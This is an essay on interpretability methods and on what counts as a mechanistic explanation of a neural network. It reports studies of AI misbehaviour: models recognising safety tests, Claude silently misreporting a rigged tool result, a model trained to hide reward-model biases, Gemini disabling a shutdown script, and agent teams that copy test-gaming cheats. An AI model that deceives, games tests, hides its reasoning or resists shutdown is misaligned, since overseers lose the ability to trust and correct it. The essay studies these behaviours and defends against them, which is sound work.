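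Tests on new inputs are more promising. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on unfamiliar names because they worked like a codebook, which is no use for entries it doesn't contain. An account of what the network really does should still work on those names. This test is hard to apply to XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so language models may be easier to study in this respect. But new inputs can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions about all of them.

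Researchers could also accept that several explanations are true. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies only a class of explanations that no available test can distinguish. On this view, researchers should report what all the explanations in that class have in common.

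Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, arguing that each network has one ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs, and that a good account must match the network's activations layer by layer, not just its outputs. This is a stricter test than ordinary faithfulness. But the test requires a map between an algorithm's steps and the network's activations, and it leaves open which maps to allow.

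Two explanations of a network can both be true if they describe it at different levels, as "The network computes XOR with two logic gates" and a full list of its weights do. But two explanations that give the same neuron different jobs in the same algorithm conflict, and accepting both would mean giving up on the question of what the neuron does.

### Which demands are at risk

These results most threaten the mechanism standard's requirement for evidence against the most plausible rivals. A high faithfulness score or a perfect match under interventions does not meet this requirement if nobody has tried other circuits, algorithms or maps. The results can also undermine claims about what each part does, as with the neuron that fits two logic gates. If the map is too flexible, even the claim that a part exists is in doubt, because the variable may exist only in the map.

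Neurons, attention heads and weights exist, and the measured effects of changing them are real. If a patch changes the output from "Paris" to "France", it has that effect even if many other patches would have it too.

The standard also doesn't require researchers to eliminate every conceivable rival explanation. Interventions ruled out 52 of the 56 XOR formulas for one network, and researchers could distinguish two methods of modular addition because the methods predict different scores. A codebook that lists the right answer for every intervention is also a rival, but it isn't a plausible account of what the network does because the network contains no such codebook.

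## Evidence from use: how AI laboratories explain deployed models

AI laboratories have to investigate models far too large for anyone to write out their mechanisms in full. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for example, an early version sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written entirely in English. To find out why, the staff used several tools, including the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and what Anthropic's staff found with it in models they were about to release.

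### From numbers to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone. The closer the estimate is to the original activation, the more the description must have conveyed about that activation.

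To use the method on Claude, researchers run Claude on some text and save the activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They give the verbalizer a prompt that asks for a description, replacing one word's vector with the activation, and the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, then reads the description. Its own activation at that layer is adjusted to produce the rebuilt version.

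Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. For the reconstructor, this is much like fitting a curve to known points. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor converts each of them, and training favours the ones that gave the closest match. The researchers measure the quality of the rebuilding as

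score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0.

Plain copies of Claude could not do this at first. The verbalizer had never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training on these guesses brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and training on the rebuilding task itself raised it to 0.6–0.8. The guesses also shaped the style of the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that the guesses introduced unknown biases.

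A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information that no reader would notice. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

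### Leads that other methods confirmed

For the Russian replies, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before Claude began to answer, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious hint in the prompt. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language Claude was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

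Claude seemed to be searching for the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone forgot to translate, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence that the descriptions gave them a useful lead. The examples explain how training could have produced the habit, but not how the network carries it out.

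Another explanation came closer to naming a mechanism. Researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then went back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the question and later outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where Claude misreported the result, so the team doubted that Claude had planned to deceive anyone.

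Researchers can also edit a description and check whether this changes what Claude does. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered Claude along the difference between them. With enough steering, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

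This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. There is also a simpler explanation for the successes. A direction made from text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Claude had planned.

A second steering experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering with the edited version produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction. The edit included no request for an odd number, so Claude's answer probably depended on what it represented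 about the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through the customer-facing service.

### Signs that Claude suspects a test

Developers test models in staged situations before release. The results mean little if a model behaves better because it recognises the staging. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude chose not to blackmail him and did not mention the possibility of a test in its written reasoning. But a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

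To measure how often this happens, the team picked 50 random tokens from Claude's side of each conversation and generated a description for each token. Another language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and a single positive flagged the whole conversation. Two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives several of the rates.

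| Setting | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming | 26% |
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Programming sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai, where users had allowed training on their data | Under 1% |

In the destructive coding test, Claude never voiced suspicion. Both flagged sessions inside Anthropic were conversations about designing tests, so it is understandable that the judge flagged them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test.

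The percentages do not measure how strongly Claude suspects a test, and they depend partly on the number of descriptions per conversation. If each description independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations with 50 descriptions would be flagged in error, and about 18% of those with 200. The method can also miss suspicion that Claude expresses. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer conversations than a reading of Claude's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the place where Claude voiced its suspicion. The judge also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", although a model might recognise a familiar kind of exercise without representing that anyone is testing it.

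A more serious doubt is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, might infer from an activation about a suspiciously tidy scenario that the scenario is a test, even if Claude had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three checks, some more relevant to this doubt than others.

The comparison of tests with real use is the weakest, because the verbalizer could infer a test from whatever makes the scenarios look staged. The same problem affects the second check, in which Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

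The third check is more informative. The researchers kept the prompts the same and steered Claude's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. They had found this direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar prompt that did not. On all six evaluations, steering towards the direction raised the rate and steering away lowered it. So the descriptions respond to something inside Claude that differs depending on whether it knows about a test. But steering may also have changed what Claude wrote, which would give the verbalizer other clues. The results support comparisons between evaluations better than they support the claim that Claude suspected a test in any particular conversation.

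### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can test such a method more strictly on a model if they trained the hidden behavior into it themselves. For an auditing game, Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper described 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the paper, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

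The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that Haiku's odd habits all came from Haiku's knowledge that reward models would favour them. With natural language autoencoders and no access to the training data, it won 12–15% of the time. Without natural language autoencoders, it won less than 3%, even when it had sparse autoencoders. In a typical win, the auditor got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, used the natural language autoencoders to generate descriptions at points along the reply, and found one that referred to known biases of reward models.

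At least five out of six audits still failed, and the descriptions did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual habits. They also didn't help when the auditor could search the documents that had planted the secret, because a search for "reward model" found the invented paper almost immediately.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights held traces of the invented paper. A description that mentioned the paper might have come from those traces rather than from the activation. If the verbalizer had relied on them alone, the choice of layer should have mattered less, but autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases and never reward models. This fits earlier work that found features for reward-model bias only at the earlier layer. The source of a description hardly matters to an auditor, who learns the secret either way,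 but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained.

### Invented details

Some descriptions are wrong. One description of the couplet about the carrot included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, of a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these errors by having a language model compare each claim with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were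 false.

The share of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training while reconstruction improved, so a high reconstruction score does not guarantee an accurate description. The researchers advise readers to look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods. This is sensible, although a verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at every token. The figures also cover only claims about the text, which readers can check against the text itself. The error rate is unknown for claims such as "Claude suspected a test", because nobody can look up whether they are true.

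### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles let researchers ask about an activation directly. An entry dated 19 December 2025 in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of Anthropic's research feed, describes them as models that answer questions about their own activations. A researcher might give an oracle an activation and ask, "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"

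Researchers train an oracle on cases where they already know the answer. They might tell a model to keep bringing up quantum mechanics, save an activation from the conversation that follows, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the assistant is doing. Researchers have known answers for only a narrow range of cases, and they have to hope that the oracle is also accurate outside that range. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers, because its output can be checked against the activation itself.

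Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found two problems. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about ten percentage points in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. One oracle, when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave an irrelevant explanation about making a brand name memorable. The researchers used a simple training method and a single set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

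A question can also hint at the expected answer. If researchers ask an oracle whether Claude represents the user as Russian, it can answer yes because that sounds plausible. The verbalizer receives no such hint, so a description that mentions Russian is better evidence. However, an oracle lets researchers ask directly about what interests them instead of waiting for a description to mention it.

### A state without a mechanism

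A description from either tool concerns something real, because the network did compute the activation, but it meets few other conditions of the mechanism standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a "black box, non-mechanistic method" and say that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. Researchers who use a probe at least know which direction it reads.

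The text also leaves out what the network does with the state. A description may correctly report that Claude suspects a test without identifying the components that produced the suspicion, or any later ones that use it in choosing a reply. The suspicion might have no effect, just as tense had none in the networks that encoded it without needing it. Researchers have to intervene to find out. The case of the rigged tool came closest to an explanation because an attribution graph supplied some of the steps.

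Whether the account assumes anything false depends on how researchers use the description. If they use it only to decide where to look next, an invented detail wastes some of their time. If they say Claude refused to blackmail the engineer because it was suspicious, but the suspicion was the verbalizer's own inference, their explanation is wrong.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Laboratories build such tools partly because they have changed their minds about how much understanding they need. Google DeepMind announced on 1 December 2025 that its interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now works on problems that seem important for the safety of future AI and judges its methods by whether they help with those problems.

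One reason was that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, and their errors in reproducing activations showed no sign of going away. When researchers removed a component, others took over its role. Modern systems also reason at length and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than a single prediction. The other reason was that models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks and behaving differently when tested.

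Google DeepMind recommends that a project start from a distant goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. The researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the goal, and try the simplest methods first. The team also welcomes exploration without a task, but aims to move on if it sees no promising results within two weeks.

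In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Researchers suspected that it had become better at recognising tests, so they steered it away from that recognition. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than anything from sparse autoencoders, though the researchers understood very little of what was going on inside Sonnet.

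The result showed that nobody should trust the 0%, but it did not show that Sonnet had behaved well because it recognised the tests, since steering could have caused some of the misbehaviour as a side effect. DeepMind names this as a core difficulty of such work. Resolving it requires comparisons with steering in other directions, or some account of what the steering changed.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In another experiment, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority over everything else,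 Gemini always complied. The experiment is strong evidence against a drive to survive at any cost, and no method for reading activations would have been quicker, but it depended on reasoning that Gemini had written down.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks into understandable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of detail.

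Lindsey puts the present need for interpretability first. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As more of a model's reasoning becomes hidden, people who read only its text will miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why and tell the public.

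These two needs call for different kinds of evidence. A monitor can be useful even if it only predicts trouble without explaining it. It also has to use little compute, which rules out natural language autoencoders for now. They write hundreds of tokens about every activation, and the researchers find them impractical for covering more than about 10,000 tokens of a conversation. An investigation into why a model attacked somebody's system has to look for causes. Anthropic's turn to practical work has not removed the need for mechanisms, because some practical questions are about what the mechanism was.

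### The case for complete understanding

DeepMind's position resembles Friedman's case for judging theories by their predictions, but it leaves more room for explanation. A proxy task, such as finding a planted goal or predicting what an intervention will do, can test understanding. For example, if one direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

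In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each value gives a little information, but it is easy to build a mistaken theory from several of them. A debugger shows the program's whole state and can reveal at once that the programmer's basic assumptions were wrong. Complete understanding would matter most where rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might when a model either behaves well or only pretends to.

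Gao also argues that knowing why a safety method works should stay useful longer than a record of its successes, because advanced AI may look very different from today's models. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again, and the same is true of a safety method that works for unknown reasons. This argument is close to Hausman's reply to Friedman that a tested program may still fail on an input nobody tried.

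DeepMind complained that researchers doing ambitious work could not tell whether they were making progress. Gao thinks they can, by replacing a component's activity with what its description predicts and measuring how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, but Gao points to the circuits in sparse models, which need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for tasks roughly as complex as the one that took 26 whole attention heads in GPT-2. The next target would be a readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

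Cammarata has since made the case more optimistically, arguing that if most neurons are already readable, researchers could study networks directly and have AI agents run large numbers of experiments.

One reader objected to Gao that nobody could hold all the detail of a large network in their head. Answering even a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. That is a good objection to complete understanding as a goal, but the mechanism standard is less demanding. An explanation can leave out whatever makes no difference, and it needs evidence only against plausible rivals. The same reader added that backup components, like those in GPT-2, make even this hard in practice.

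Another reader raised a problem for the pragmatic side. When developers train a model to avoid setting off a monitor, they reward it for hiding whatever the monitor detects. A method that finds the source of the bad behaviour would let them correct the source instead, and might be harder to fool.

### Whether success carries over

A blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that DeepMind's approach combines the disadvantages of studying a model's internals with those of judging research by task performance. Looking inside a model takes substantial resources, and if researchers must also beat simple methods on a task, the projects that survive will be those that raised a score, whether or not anybody learned anything. The post suggests that natural language autoencoders, its example, may fail on both counts, since they do not show how Claude works and might invent the thoughts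 they are supposed to detect.

The autoencoders raised the auditor's success rate at least fourfold, so the charge that they fail at safety work is too harsh. But that success rate shows how a score can replace understanding, because a description counts as equally good whether it came from Haiku's activation or from the verbalizer's memory.

DeepMind acknowledges that a proxy can mislead, and gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model admits in its reasoning that it is about to lie. If a test set contains 100 lies, all with such admissions, this detector will catch every one, and so will a detector that responds to the intention to deceive. But if a later model lies without admitting it, the first detector will miss those lies. DeepMind advises continually asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal, and testing on different data.

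Joshi and colleagues reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that this advice already relies on what the pragmatic view hoped to avoid. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if we can rule out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. Ruling them out is a problem of identifiability. The perfect score on 100 lies does not distinguish the two detectors, but a smaller test that included unadmitted lies could.

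People sometimes rely on a method without knowing why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and they were right to, because it had helped a great many patients and the next patient was likely to resemble them. AI laboratories are in a weaker position when they are concerned about a future model that may differ from every model they can test. They need some reason to think that whatever made a method work on current models will also be present in the future one. That reason doesn't have to be a full account of the network. For the lie detector, it would be enough to show that it responds to the intention to deceive and that later models still represent that intention in the same way.

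## Where the comparison with human actors fails

People attribute intentions to one another, such as an "intention to deceive", and analytical sociologists built their standard on such attributions. They explain what a town does by what its residents want, believe and can do, and they usually stop there. A neural network isn't made up of people, so researchers who apply the mechanism standard to networks need separate evidence for some of what sociologists take for granted.

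### Parts that researchers have to find

A sociologist who studies segregation can take for granted that households exist and where one ends and the next begins, but interpretability researchers start with billions of weights and no given set of units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the obvious candidates, such as neurons, weights and attention heads, often don't match meaningful functions.

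Learned features are easier to describe, but their number depends partly on the researchers' settings. Suppose a small autoencoder finds one feature for Texan cities, and a larger one trained on the same activations finds separate features for Dallas, Houston and Austin. Researchers call this feature splitting, and many take it as a sign that they have not yet found the network's true units.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true set of features, much as Hedström and Ylikoski deny that sociology has one privileged level of explanation. On this view, the choice between one Texan feature and three depends on the question. One might be enough to explain how a model identifies a city's state, but not why it confuses Dallas with Houston.

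This seems right, but it removes only the demand for a unique set of parts. The parts still have to affect what is being explained. Somebody could divide a town's residents into twelve groups by month of birth, and the groups would exist, but no household moves because of them. Sociologists rarely need to defend choosing people as the parts, whereas interpretability researchers have to show that the network's later computation uses the part they have named.

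Researchers also have to label the part correctly. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, the thing in the world it stands for. The word "feature" can mean either. Researchers can find a direction the network uses and still be wrong about its content, as Anthropic's team was about the arithmetic feature it labelled "sum ends in 5".

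### Parts without reasons

According to Hedström and Ylikoski, Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, did not accept a link between large-scale facts as an explanation until someone had broken it down into intelligible patterns of individual action. "He answered the advertisement because he wanted a job" is intelligible to anyone who has wanted something. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total, but it has no reason for its output.

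Interpretability researchers nevertheless use words from human life, saying that heads "read" and "inhibit" and that features "detect". In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) warned that anyone who calls an event in a brain a message or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", because something must then understand the message. The theorist still has to find a mechanism that does this without any intelligence of its own.

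For example, someone might say that GPT-2's S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to ignore "John". Researchers can replace this with a mechanical description by showing that these heads lower the number that determines how much the name movers copy from the position of "John". In the small network that adds modulo 113, researchers could describe nearly the whole computation mechanically, because they could write out the main steps as trigonometry.

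Explanations of a neural network can reach a lower level than explanations in sociology, which stop at the individual. The only level below a network's neurons is arithmetic that its designers chose. These explanations don't give readers the feeling of understanding that comes from recognising a motive, but as Watts argued, that feeling is not good evidence that an explanation is correct.

### Assumptions that psychology cannot check

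Psychologists can show that a sociologist's assumption about people is false. For example, a memory experiment could refute the assumption that residents remember every neighbour they have had. Assumptions about neural networks are mostly mathematical, so researchers need other ways to test them.

| Assumption | How it can fail | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity: the network stores a property along a single direction | A network that places numbers on a circle has no one direction for "larger" | Compare linear with non-linear descriptions, then intervene using each |
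| Sparsity: only a few units matter at a time | Thousands of weak activations may together affect the answer | Switch off the weak activations and measure how much worse the network does |
| Independence: a part can change while the others carry on as before | In GPT-2, backup heads take over when the name movers are missing | Remove parts in combination as well as one at a time |

Results about people also tend to carry over from one group to another better than results about networks do. Findings about memory in one group of adults mostly hold for the next, whereas a small change in a network's width could change how it adds. Researchers may therefore have to repeat these tests on every network. However, they can test the network they want to explain, while a sociologist usually has to trust that the residents of a town resemble the volunteers in a laboratory.

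### A true account that nobody can read

Sociologists seldom have conclusive evidence about what individuals did and why. Ylikoski describes a ranking of tests for causal stories, which political scientists have compared to police work. An alibi eliminates a suspect, but the lack of one proves little. A smoking gun in a suspect's hand is strong evidence of guilt, but its absence doesn't clear them. A clear video of the shooting would establish guilt or innocence. Most evidence in the social sciences is weaker than any of these, and Ylikoski calls it "straw in the wind".

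Interpretability researchers have much better access to what they study than sociologists do. They can inspect every weight, repeat any run and change one number at a time. The weights give them a complete and accurate account of the computation, though not a readable one. Ylikoski quotes Michael Macy and Andreas Flache's revision of Epstein's motto: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it."

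Dennett's *The intentional stance* (1987) describes Martians who can calculate every physical movement on Earth. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Someone who recomputes a model's answer weight by weight is in much the same position.

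Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, also proposes a test for whether a pattern is real: some description of the data must be shorter than a full list. One of his examples is a picture with ten rows of 90 dots, each row having ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule takes far fewer, even if a few misprints have to be listed too. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine misprints would add only about 90. If the dots were random, no description would be shorter than the full list.

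By this test, a readable description of a network can capture something real without being exact. To count as an explanation under the mechanism standard, it must also describe the process that produces the output. "Storms follow a falling barometer" is a short, mostly accurate summary of the weather record, but it doesn't explain storms because it doesn't describe what produces them.

### When the whole model is the actor

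Suppose a town installs cameras and theft falls. A sociologist might explain this by saying that potential thieves believed somebody was watching them. That explains a change in the town as a whole by the beliefs of individual residents, who are parts of it.

Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and researchers say that it believed somebody was watching. The explanation sounds the same, but here the behaviour and the belief both belong to the whole model, so the researchers have said nothing about its parts.

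| Outcome to explain | Parts | Where the explanation can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A town's theft rate | Residents | What residents believed, wanted and were able to do |
| One resident's honesty | That person's mental processes | How those processes work |
| One model's good behaviour in a test | Features, attention heads or neurons | What each part computes |
| Cheating in a team of AI agents | Agents | What each agent saw and did |

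Interpretability is therefore closer to the work that sociologists leave to psychologists. But it doesn't follow that beliefs explain nothing about a model.

Dennett defended such explanations with the example of a chess computer. Someone can predict its moves from its physics (the physical stance), from its program (the design stance), or by asking what a rational player who wanted to win would do (the intentional stance). Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the code, so an opponent did best to treat the computer as a rational player. Dennett did not think it mattered whether the computer really had beliefs, as long as attributing them helped explain and predict what it did.

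This is close to Friedman's case for as-if assumptions, but Dennett acknowledged its limits. He was confident that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say 35. He could predict the same of Martians who could multiply and wanted to answer correctly. We therefore learn nothing from the prediction's success about how the mathematicians or the Martians are built. Such explanations assume rationality, which Dennett thought psychology has to explain.

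The philosopher David Chalmers makes a stronger case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because he wants to find beliefs and goals from what happens inside a model. He argues that listing the active concepts is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to. If a model represents that banks often refuse loans to some group, it matters a great deal whether this is a belief about the world or a goal. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", software that would record such states as they arise. A log from a chess game might list the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

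Chalmers argues that a broader kind of state than belief could explain a model's behaviour, even if, as some people would object, a model has no mind and so cannot believe anything. His example is a thermostat, which represents the temperature and has a target whether or not it has a mind. He also disagrees with those who would say that the algorithm already explains everything, because he thinks most things have more than one good explanation. He accepts that an algorithm will often predict better, but says that it may be too complex for people to follow, may miss generalisations, and doesn't give the system's reasons.

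The project goes back to David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined having all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from them. Nobody has that much information about a person, but researchers have nearly that much about a model.

Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that plays the board game Othello. They trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles, then changed an activation so that a black tile registered as white. The network's next moves suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network had an internal state that represented the tile and affected its play, whereas an as-if assumption has no such evidence to support it.

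Another of Chalmers's examples shows that attributing a belief to a model can predict responses the model doesn't give. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably give both responses. Chalmers also says that present methods don't easily extend to goals, and warns that principles of human psychology may not hold for AI.

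"It believed it was being watched" can explain why a model behaved better in one setting than in another only if researchers have found an internal state that carries this information and shown that changing it changes the behaviour. Even then, the explanation leaves out the steps from the state to the behaviour. Without the internal evidence, the belief is only an as-if assumption, which may stop predicting the behaviour when conditions change. For example, if the model is responding to how tidy a scenario looks, it could behave well in a tidy real situation and badly in a messy test.

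### How cheating spreads among agents

The sociological scheme applies much more directly to a team of AI agents. Each agent is a running copy of a model with its own instructions and conversation. Researchers know these units in advance, and the outcome belongs to the team.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads in such teams, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the problem.

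Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, which shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

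Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All three lower arrows of Coleman's diagram are present. The record changes an agent's situation, the agent acts, and its submission enters the record that other agents read.

Vaid considered two explanations of why agents copy a cheat. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the cheat may show them a method that works. To separate these, Vaid kept the code the same but added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Since the method was available in both cases, permission must have made some difference. But in another experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, so the method probably matters too.

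The agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying, but a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause, so Vaid rightly gives the label experiments more weight. Vaid also trained a probe on the open model Llama 3.1 8B to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw it without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, and the probe shows only a correlation in a different model, so this is weak evidence about what happens inside Luna.

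Because the agents' weights never changed, any habit could persist only through the text they received. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and no agent's work was labelled. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. That comparison is less conclusive than the label experiments because, apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not assign agents their cheating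 neighbours. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

These experiments also bear on Opp's objection that people in the same situation act differently because they want and believe different things. Copies of one model start out the same, so differences in their behaviour must come from what they have seen or from chance in how they generate text. The situation can therefore explain much of their behaviour. But Opp's objection applies again when the models differ. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

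### When nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked why a team can act less safely than a single agent running the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not talk to one another. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

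The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the other 73, the average was already $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

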